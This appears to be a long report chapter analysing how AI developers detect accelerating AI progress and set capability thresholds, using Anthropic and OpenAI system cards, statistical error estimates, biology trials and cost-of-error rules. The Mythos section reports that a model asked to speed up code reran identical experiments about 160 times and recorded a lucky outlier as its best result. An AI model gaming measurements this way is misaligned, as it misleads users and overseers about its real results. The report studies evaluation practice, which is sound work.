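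OpenAI measures progress in "generational" improvements, such as the one from its model o1 to o3, and gives one such improvement in four weeks as an example of a fivefold speed-up. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, o3 is 0.23 units above o1. At the average pace since 2023, that gain would take about 22 weeks, so OpenAI's example is roughly a fivefold speed-up. The gap is about 5.5 index points. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference has a standard error of 2.8, so one generation in four weeks would be only moderately convincing evidence of a speed-up. Three generations in twelve weeks would produce a gap nearly six times the standard error, so the requirement that the speed-up last several months makes the statistical evidence much stronger.

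The two numerical thresholds can describe the same amount of extra progress. Let the baseline rate be r points a year. Doubling that rate for a year adds r points beyond the baseline. Progress at five times the baseline rate for three months adds 4r × ¼, which is also r. Anterola and colleagues therefore read "several months" as three and propose the fivefold version as a common rule for all three companies.

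The two thresholds are equivalent only at those exact durations. A company that permanently doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's condition on the rate after one year and gain another r points in each following year, but it would never meet the fivefold rule. Equivalence also requires the same baseline, but Anthropic's earlier policies used 2018–2024, while OpenAI uses 2024 alone. If progress did nearly double in speed in April 2024, most of OpenAI's baseline year falls in the faster period.

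### Claude Mythos Preview

The first serious test of such a threshold came in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced an in-house version of the Epoch index. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic took the highest-scoring setting of each of its models and dropped the models that did not advance its own frontier. It then fitted two lines, one on each side of a break, and repeated the fit with the break at each of the three models before Mythos.

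The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break was placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope barely changes, so nearly all the difference between the ratios comes from the later slope. Only one new model comes after Opus 4.6, Mythos itself, released 61 days later. With a cut-off of 2, progress counts as having sped up only if the break is at Opus 4.6.

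Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It concluded that the upward bend was there but its size varied significantly with the data and the method. Mythos's score was particularly uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. The reported error bars come from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they capture uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks better than any error the benchmarks share.

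Despite the bend, Anthropic decided that Mythos had not crossed its threshold, but said it was less confident in this judgment than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that, in daily use, Mythos did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, a user asked Mythos to speed up some code. The model then ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in search of a lucky measurement, and recorded a favourable outlier as its new best result.

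A small survey was consistent with that decision but showed some disagreement. Of 18 employees, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

### One jump or a faster trend

A single model above the old trend line can mean that progress has sped up, or that it jumped once and will continue at the old pace. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and normally gains 16 points a year. If its pace doubles, its next three models will be about 4, 8 and 12 points above the old line. If it instead makes a one-off jump of 6 points, all three will be about 6 points above the line. With a standard error of 2 points per model, an analyst can't tell the two cases apart from the first release and can do so only poorly from the second. The third release,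 nine months after the change, lets the analyst tell them apart fairly well.

Later models from Anthropic therefore provide better evidence than further analysis of Mythos. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, nine days after Mythos. According to its system card, the trend through Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line and Mythos was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. With eight earlier models and a standard error of 2 points per score, a new score would typically deviate from the extended line by about 2.5 points. Opus 4.7 was well within the noise, while Mythos's deviation was 2.3 times the typical size.

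The public index suggests something similar. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists the model at 157, up from 156 for Opus 4.6. A trend of 14 points a year would predict a gain of nearly 3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes Mythos's lead to its greater size. If he is right, moving to a larger model produced a one-time gain, and the smaller Opus models stayed on the earlier trend.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, continued the series with 11 tests instead of 25. On that smaller set, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. The gain of 1.4 points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in six weeks is close to the 1.6 that the old trend predicts. Opus 4.8 is a better test than Opus 4.7 of whether using Mythos sped up progress, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, three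 months before Opus 4.8 was released but only seven weeks before Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.8 score still shows no sign of faster progress, but a gap of six weeks is too short to show much on its own.

Neither Opus model changed the slope ratios, because Anthropic calculates them from frontier models only. A model far above the trend line raises the ratios at once, but later models that return to the line don't lower them, because they score below the outlier and are excluded. At 13.6 points a year, a model on the old trend would not have overtaken Mythos Preview until about September 2026. Until then, the ratios could show further acceleration but not a return to the old trend. Fitting separate lines to models of similar size, or including every major release, would remove this bias.

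In June, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Because they share an underlying model, they should count as one point in the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. If the index scores Opus 5 no higher than Fable 5, Opus 5 would also drop out of a slope fitted only to frontier models, however closely it followed the old trend.

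### Five times the trend for three months

The fivefold rule of Anterola and colleagues uses subtraction instead of the two fitted lines. The recent rate is the difference between the scores of two frontier models from the same company, divided by the time between their releases. The baseline is a slope from a fixed earlier period. If the two models were released less than three months apart, the rule compares the newer one with the company's most recent frontier model released at least three months before it.

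The baseline has to stay fixed, for the same reason the trend line in a control chart does. If it were updated to match recent progress, a company's progress could become many times faster over a decade without ever reaching five times its recent pace.

For Mythos, the team read the scores off Anthropic's chart. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 357 days apart, scored 122 and 138, which gives a baseline of 16.4 points a year. Opus 4.6 scored 152, but it was only 61 days older than Mythos, so the rule uses the earlier Opus 4.5 instead.

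| Predecessor | Gain to Mythos (161) | Time | Rate (points a year) | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (145) | 16 points | 134 days | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 (152) | 9 points | 61 days | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Reading scores off a chart adds some error, which affects the rate more when the window is short. A 1-point error in either score changes the 61-day rate by 6 points a year.

Uncertainty in the scores is a more serious problem. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, about what Epoch's published intervals imply for leading models. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of 2.8 points. Dividing this by the time between releases gives the standard error of the rate. The last column of the table shows how often a company that stayed exactly on a trend of 16.4 points a year would appear to have at least doubled its pace.

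| Time between the models | Standard error of the rate (points a year) | Chance of an apparent doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 61 days | 17 | 17% |
| Three months | 11 | 7% |
| 134 days | 8 | 2% |
| One year | 3 | practically zero |

Over 61 days, the error is as large as the baseline slope. The ratio of 3.29 therefore has a 95% interval from roughly 1.0 to 5.6, which is compatible both with no acceleration and with crossing the fivefold threshold. Over 134 days, the ratio is 2.66, with an interval from about 1.4 to 4.0. The longer comparison supports the conclusion that Mythos was below five times the trend, but it can't establish whether Anthropic's progress had doubled.

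The assumption of independent errors may be too pessimistic. Mythos scored about 161 in the original chart and 158.3 on the smaller set of tests in May, but its lead over Opus 4.7 changed little, from about 4.5 points in the earlier analysis to 4.2 on the smaller set. This suggests that part of the error shifts all models' scores together and cancels out in a comparison. If the remaining error were 1 point per model, the standard errors in the table would be half as large.

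A cut-off as high as five times the trend makes false alarms very unlikely. A company must gain 20.4 points in three months to meet the rule, while ordinary progress brings 4.1. A company that had doubled its pace would expect to gain 8.2 points and would pass by luck about once in 100,000 times. A company at exactly five times the trend would pass half the time. The rule is therefore a dependable test for extreme acceleration but will almost never detect a moderate one.

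A cumulative sum of deviations from the old trend could detect that progress has sped up. With quarterly releases, a known trend and the usual settings, the sum would reach its alarm limit at the second release after the pace doubled, or after about six months. A one-off jump of 5.8 points would also raise an alarm, at the third release, so someone would still have to check whether the deviations were growing.

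The choice of baseline can change whether Mythos crosses the fivefold threshold. Anterola and colleagues allow a baseline of either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, but the slope they used for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely after the break that Ho and colleagues found. If Anthropic had previously improved at the industry's earlier pace of about 8.4 points a year, a rate of 43.6 would be 5.2 times the baseline, and Mythos would have crossed the threshold. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's index and the public one use different tests, but it shows that a fivefold rule needs an agreed baseline as much as an agreed multiple.

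The choice of dates can matter nearly as much. The team would ideally use the date a model became available inside the company. That is when it could begin to help with research, and using release dates would let a company avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 to the first internal use of Mythos gives 92 days and a ratio of 3.9. This mixes a release date with an internal one and probably overstates the pace, but outsiders rarely know the internal dates for every model.

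### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A faster trend doesn't show that AI systems caused the speedup, since a company may also have hired more researchers, bought more computers or trained a larger model. Anthropic defines its threshold by the acceleration that AI contributes, because any of these causes could push total acceleration over a threshold, but only acceleration from AI can reinforce itself.

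Anthropic nevertheless considers the total a useful first check, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it much. This is usually sensible, but it can fail. If growth in computing power slowed, so that human-led progress fell from 16 to 11 points a year, and AI systems contributed another 5, the trend would look unchanged even though a feedback loop could be starting.

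For Mythos, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The most direct was that the people behind the advances it could identify confirmed in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

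Anthropic's second reason was that gains in its staff's productivity speed up progress by much less than the gains themselves, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. In a survey, staff estimated how productive Mythos made them compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times as productive. The Opus 4.7 system card describes the survey as an informal opt-in poll with 130 responses. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one staff reported, or roughly fortyfold.

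If the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power e, the estimate that a fortyfold productivity gain doubles the pace implies that 40^e = 2, so e is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then multiply the pace by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. The result is sensitive to e, which nobody has measured well. If e were 0.4, the same fourfold gain would multiply the pace by about 1.7, and a gain of less than sixfold would double it.

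The third reason was that early reports of major discoveries by Mythos had proved overstated on inspection. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it followed up only positive claims and so would have missed any contribution that nobody noticed at first.

Finally, the slope measures past progress. Earlier models helped build Mythos, and any help from Mythos itself can only appear in later releases. Anthropic concludes that the bend, even if AI caused it, would not be evidence about Mythos. Anterola and colleagues find this less reassuring. If progress has already accelerated before the newest model can contribute, they expect it to accelerate further once the model does, so a threshold crossing measured this way comes late.

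They suggest checking the cause by asking whether scores on tests of AI research skills are also rising much faster, and whether the company's use of computing power for training and experiments departed from its trend at the same time. If it did, computing power may explain the change. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic was more direct because it estimated AI's own contribution, which a slope ratio can't measure.

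How much the cause of an acceleration matters depends on the decision. Anterola and colleagues argue that an unusually fast rate of progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because the risks of misuse grow with capability and defenders have less time to prepare for each new model. But forecasting whether the acceleration will continue requires knowing the cause, since a company can move to a larger model size only occasionally, whereas AI systems that speed up research may do so more with every generation.

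## Capability thresholds in company safety decisions

A capability threshold describes something a model might help people do, such as make a biological weapon. Developers cannot test this directly, so they choose safer tests, decide which score on each would be worrying, and judge what the combined results mean. Better statistical methods reduce errors in the scores, but not errors in choosing the tests or interpreting the results.

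### From a written threshold to a decision

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its policy had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such weapons. It would cross the higher one if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Crossing the lower threshold required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous content and stronger protection against theft of the model. Crossing the higher one required the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

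To reach a decision about Opus 4.5 from these descriptions, Anthropic concentrated on biology and listed four kinds of test for the lower threshold and six for the higher one. Most tests had their own cut-off. On a multiple-choice virology test, the cut-off was the average score of human experts, 22.1%. On a set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted as reassuring, a score above 80% counted as alarming, and scores in between called for more testing. An outside expert questioned the model over two days and wrote a report, which had no numerical cut-off. One team at Anthropic summarised the results and a second team criticised the summary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision.

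Anthropic treats the cut-offs on individual tests as reference points, so a model can pass several of them without crossing the capability threshold. The weakest step in the assessment is often inferring a threat from test results. Anthropic said much of its uncertainty about Opus 4.5 came from its limited understanding of state weapons programmes. Longer tests would not have improved that understanding, which was limited partly because Anthropic can't access the relevant information.

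### Ruling out and ruling in

Many tests of dangerous abilities are what Anthropic calls rule-out tests. If a model scores below the cut-off, the developer can be confident that it lacks the ability. A score above the cut-off means the test can no longer rule the ability out, but it doesn't prove that the model has it. A rule-in test aims to show that the model has the ability, so it needs harder tasks and consistent success. Most of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4.5 were rule-out tests.

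Opus 4.5 nearly exhausted the tests used to rule out that a model had reached the AI research threshold, which at the time was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. It scored 0.604 on a suite of research tasks, where the cut-off was 0.6. It solved 21 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, or 46.7%, where the cut-off was 50%.

Neither result is far enough from its cut-off to be conclusive. The first is a weighted average, and Anthropic chose the weights partly by judging each task's quality, so slightly different weights could have put the model below 0.6. Anthropic's rule for the second averages ten runs. With Miller's evenly spaced difficulties, that average has a standard error of 4.7 points, and the chance that the true level is above 50% is about 24%. Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey of 18 staff, most of them heavy users of its models. None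 of them thought Opus 4.5 could do the whole job.

A developer that wants to rule out an ability should prefer to overestimate it. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from any version of the model, including versions without safety training. The highest of several scores tends to be too high, which errs on the side of caution here. The same practice would cause false alarms in a test meant to confirm an ability.

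The long virology tasks use a best-of-five score for both purposes. On the first task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 0.79. Anthropic sensibly described Opus 4.6 as being at the 0.8 rule-in cut-off. Applied literally, the cut-off would imply that the newest model had lost an ability its predecessors had.

By then the rule-out tests could mostly no longer show that a model was below the threshold. Opus 4.5 had exceeded the rule-out cut-off on three of six computational biology tasks, and Opus 4.6 exceeded it on all six. Anthropic said its automated tests for the higher biology threshold were largely saturated, and it turned to trials with people and interviews by experts, which take longer and give noisier results.

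### What each error costs

If a developer can neither rule an ability out nor rule it in, it still has to decide whether to add safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous enough to need them. If the developer adds them, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F, whenever the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it doesn't add them, it pays the cost of a miss, M, whenever the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is pM. Adding the safeguards is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

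p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, even if the model is probably harmless.

The rule also determines how large a safety margin should be. In the worked case, suppose danger starts at an underlying level of 60 and the developer knows little besides the score. The table gives the score at which the developer should act, first with the original standard error of 4 points and then with a more precise test.

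| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds | Cut-off, standard error 4 | Cut-off, standard error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 times | 25% | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| 9 times | 10% | 54.9 | 57.4 |
| 19 times | 5% | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| 99 times | 1% | 50.7 | 55.3 |

The margin is proportional to the standard error, so a developer with a more precise test can safely wait longer before acting. The rule in the fourth row is equivalent to declaring a crossing when the upper confidence limit reaches 60. Anyone who uses that rule implicitly treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

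M should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent half of the total harm, a ratio of 9 becomes 4.5, and the developer should act at a probability of 18% instead of 10%. Weaker safeguards therefore need stronger evidence to be worth adding.

A less costly measure is justified at a lower threshold. Suppose extra monitoring costs 1 unit and would prevent 49 units of harm if the model is dangerous. Monitoring is then worthwhile once the probability of danger reaches 2%, which corresponds to a score of about 51.8 in the worked case, while the full safeguards can wait until 54.9. Early-warning levels rest on this reasoning, and they also give the developer time to prepare. If the full safeguards take two releases to build and the model family gains 2 points per release, work on them has to start 4 points early, at about 51.

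The weakness of the cost rule is that nobody knows F and M well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for national AI policy in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under the researchers' direction. They note that the harm from too little preparation is vivid, while the harm from too much, such as research that never happens, is diffuse. People may therefore underestimate F. They also warn that an appeal to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precaution. Under the cost rule, someone who sets M at a million times F would have to act on a probability of one in a million, and no test could show that the probability was lower. Sarma and colleagues still think security measures should assume fast progress, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous ability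 is far worse than building evaluation capacity too early.

### A virology trial with a cut-off of 2

The most direct test for Anthropic's higher biology threshold was a trial in which experts with doctorates wrote step-by-step plans for reconstructing a virus. One group could use the model, and a control group had only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme, which gives each plan a fractional score and counts up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic registered two results in advance as important signals: the model group averaging more than twice the control group's score, or averaging fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

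The table shows the results as Anthropic first reported them.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score with the model | Ratio to control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | Not stated | 6.6 |

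Dividing the scores by the ratios gives control-group scores of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. Opus 4.5 fell 0.01 short of the average score of 0.678 it needed to reach the cut-off.

In its written accounts of these trials, Anthropic doesn't give the number of participants or a confidence interval for any of the ratios. Its separate creative biology trial for Opus 4.6 had 20 participants. As an illustration, if each group in the virology trials had ten people and a standard deviation of 40% of the average score, the 95% interval would be about 1.4 to 2.8 for the Opus 4.5 ratio and about 1.3 to 2.6 for the Opus 4 ratio. The chance that the true ratio was at least 2 would be 47% for Opus 4.5 and 30% for Opus 4. With the same relative standard deviation, a trial would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a ratio of 1.82 from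 one of 1.97.

The trials support the conclusion that both Opus models helped experts a good deal, because even the lower ends of these illustrative intervals are well above 1. They don't show that the help increased from one model to the next. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives the average score with Opus 4.5 as 0.61 instead of 0.668, without explaining the change. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would be 1.80, slightly below the ratio for Opus 4.

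The later drop with Opus 4.6 is no better evidence of a decline. In that system card, average scores were 0.50 with two days, 0.52 with three and 0.61 with four, and critical failures were 8.4, 6.6 and 5.6 respectively. The results therefore follow the time allowed more closely than the order in which Anthropic released the models. Comparing each group with its own control group is the right way to correct for this, but Anthropic gives no ratio for Opus 4.6. In the creative biology trial, participants with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 did about twice as well as the control group, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

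A ratio is also an awkward cut-off. Extra time raised the control group's score, which makes doubling it harder, and if that score were above 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, no model could double it. On the original figures, the difference between the groups grew by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33, while the ratio rose by only 8%.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered the cut-off on critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach, though Opus 4.6 would have missed either. It no longer mentioned the ratio of 2. Anthropic believes the new cut-off better represents the obstacles people would meet in carrying out a complex plan. A lower cut-off also makes sense because a single critical failure would probably ruin a plan, as Anthropic had noted when it tested Opus 4.5. If failures occur at random, only about 1% of plans have none when the average is 4.5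 per plan, compared with 17% when it is 1.8. But real participants differ in skill, and the danger comes from the best plans, so the share of plans without a critical failure would be a better measure than the average.

Passing the cut-off would not have meant that the model was dangerous either, since Anthropic considered both signals highly conservative. The decision to act depends as much on how likely a doubling is to mean danger as on whether the model achieved one. Suppose a true ratio of 2 or more means real danger one time in five, and a lower ratio never does. With the illustrative 47% chance of such a ratio, the probability that Opus 4.5 is dangerous is about 9%. That is just under the 10% at which a developer should act if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a ratio of 2 or more means danger one time in four instead, the probability is about 12% and the developer should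 act.

### Acting on what a developer cannot rule out

After testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave people with basic training the kind of help described in the lower threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the developer can't show that it hasn't. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy that it put these safeguards in place at a reasonable cost to the company. If a false alarm costs little, the cost rule favours acting on a low probability.

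OpenAI went through a similar process with GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition of its highest level, Critical. A model reaches this level if it can use tools to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber skills and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

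OpenAI's first step was temporary and reversible, so it made sense on weaker evidence than the final classification would need. "Cannot rule out" is still vague, since it could cover a probability of 2% as well as one of 60%. If a developer published even a rough estimate of the probability, outsiders could compare it with the measures the developer took.

Precautionary classification works less well for persuading others. A developer that acts at exactly 10% probability will be wrong about nine models in ten, and its policy can still be right. But a rival or a government that sees the classification learns only that the model might be dangerous. Anthropic reports that it had hoped to convince other companies and governments to act by showing that a model had crossed a threshold, but it found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its own uncertainty weakened its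 case to outsiders.

Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where test results don't establish whether a model's risk is low or high. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more capable models are available by the time they finish. A larger sample makes this detection delay worse, because recruiting and supervising more people takes longer.

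Version 3 of the policy responds by relying less on preset tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps written thresholds but says Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed them. It recommends that developers be required to make a strong argument that the risk is low when a model crosses a threshold, but acknowledges that they may disagree about what counts as a good argument. Anthropic will publish regular risk reports and submit some of them to outside reviewers. The company no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because it believes that if a careful company stops while others continue, the world could be less safe.

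Anthropic had already found a way to avoid judging close cases for one threshold. Under its earlier policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to argue in writing that the model's risk of sabotage was acceptably low. With Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. If the reports are easy enough to write, this can take less work than determining whether each model has crossed it.

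### Deriving the cut-off from the risk

A capability threshold is a substitute for the quantity that matters, the risk of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether developers should set limits on the risk itself, as other industries do. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For each plant, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

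A limit on risk can produce a capability threshold. Suppose ten groups try to make a weapon each year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1% a year. If a regulator allows AI to add at most 1 percentage point, a model may at most double each group's chance, which sets the threshold at a ratio of 2. If there are really 50 such groups, the yearly chance starts at about 5%, and the same limit allows a ratio of only 1.2. Miscounting the groups moves the threshold by more than any difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and no test of the model can correct the count.

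Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because they specify directly what society will accept and make it harder to decide afterwards that a risk is tolerable. But they think current estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. As risk estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly.

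The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes much the same position. The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, so it represents the companies that would have to follow the rules. The paper compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds and compute thresholds (limits on the computing power used in training). Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, since better methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it. The Forum therefore considers compute thresholds a first filter at best, and capability thresholds a workable compromise. Its main reservation is that capability thresholds can fail to account for how people will use a model after release.

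Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm from a success. They then adjust the estimate for how widely the developer releases the model. The estimate is lower if only approved testers can use the model than if it is on public sale, and may be higher still if anyone can download and modify it. This can justify different safeguards for two releases of the same model, as with Astra's full cyber abilities.

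Their results also show how little data there is for such estimates. They use a figure of $500 billion for yearly damage from cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A California law they cite treats damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic, but that is only 0.2% of the central estimate, so an increase of that size would be impossible to see in the yearly total. For biology, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any numerical limit.

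### Whether to fix the line in advance

The strongest practical argument for fixed thresholds is that they commit a company to safeguards before it has a finished model and customers waiting for it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds, companies improvise more when deciding on safeguards, and that setting them early gives developers time to prepare for dangers that take a long time to address. There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against weapons-related content, which it needed to comply with ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

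Fixing thresholds in advance also limits how far a company can reinterpret results. Anthropic set no cut-off in advance for its survey about Opus 4.6, which asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Three said this was likely and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted those five, found that they had misunderstood the threshold or took a more pessimistic view on reflection, and reported the result as none out of 16. The clarifications may well have been correct, but Anthropic doesn't report asking the other 11 whether they had misunderstood too, and checking only the "yes" answers can only lower the count. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, an outside review, agrees with the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford that the case for keeping Opus 4.6 below ASL-4 was flimsy, though its author would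 probably have accepted the release with the existing safeguards after proper testing.

Written rules also leave room for dispute. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 discussion, quotes Anthropic's admission that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy, although one reading of the policy required it to change the text first. Anthropic considered the new tests stronger. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified its AI research threshold after readers pointed out unclear wording in version 3. In such cases, outsiders can at least compare what a company did with what it wrote.

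Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests, so nobody else can verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also worry that a company with a vague or lenient threshold puts pressure on stricter rivals to match it. They propose a common minimum standard, with a shared way of measuring it, that any company could exceed. They cite METR's review of 12 company policies, which found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, so a common minimum would be new to some companies.

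One argument against fixed thresholds is that they give false precision. Neither a cut-off of 0.6 on a research suite nor the weights behind the score came from evidence about danger, though the number looks objective. Fixed tests also saturate within a model generation or two, so a company that has promised to use them is left with a rule that always gives the same answer.

A fixed threshold can also give companies a reason to stay just below it. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to encourage companies to produce low estimates. With capability tests, a developer can influence the result through its choice of harness. On one test of code optimisation, where the cut-off was a 300-fold speedup, Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times as fast with a new harness. That was more than double its result with Anthropic's standard harness, so the standard result must have been below the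 cut-off. Anthropic reported the higher figure, but a less scrupulous company could have used only the standard harness. A threshold therefore needs a rule about how hard the evaluator must try to get a high score.

Sarma and colleagues go further and advise against treating indicators of AI progress as tripwires that automatically set off a response. They observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people argue about their significance when they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They still want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automating more than half of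 AI research. Decision-makers would then have to reassess the situation, but their response would not be set in advance.

That suits governments better than companies, which must decide about a particular model within weeks. A company could instead keep its main thresholds and add intermediate warning levels with fixed, modest responses. These are needed because of how the main thresholds are written. Anthropic's current threshold for novel biological weapons covers the whole path from design to use, which nobody can ethically test in full. Evaluators have to establish separately that the model can help with each step, and if they are unsure about one, they can conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. For example, if there are four steps and a model can help with all of them, evaluators with an independent 80% chance of establishing each will establish all four only 41% of the time.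 In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but it introduced protections against the threat anyway. With a warning level, a company would commit to such protections beforehand.

Warning levels should apply to quantities that a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a plan with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct it. Anthropic says of its AI research threshold that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. Adding warning levels produces more false alarms, but each is less disruptive. In the illustrative virology trial with ten people per group, a model with a true ratio of 2 would exceed a cut-off of 2 half the time, but it would exceed a warning level of 1.5 about 95% of the time. A model with a true ratio of 1.2 would set off the warning in about 11% of trials,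 which is acceptable if the response is a larger trial and some extra monitoring.

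## Measuring progress in safety

Safety tests usually count failures, such as how often a model deceives its user or ignores a restriction. They use the same statistics as capability tests, but the results have to meet a much harder standard. A few successes are enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it almost never does something takes a very large number of runs without a failure.

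Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult simulated network attack in all 12 of its runs. With 95% confidence, its true success rate under those conditions is at least 78%, which is enough to establish the ability. Twelve runs without misbehaviour would show, with the same confidence, only that the model misbehaves less than 22% of the time, which is too weak a guarantee to justify releasing it.

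### Failures too rare to see

If a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table gives the expected number of failures in a million uses if the true rate equals the limit.

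| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% limit | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
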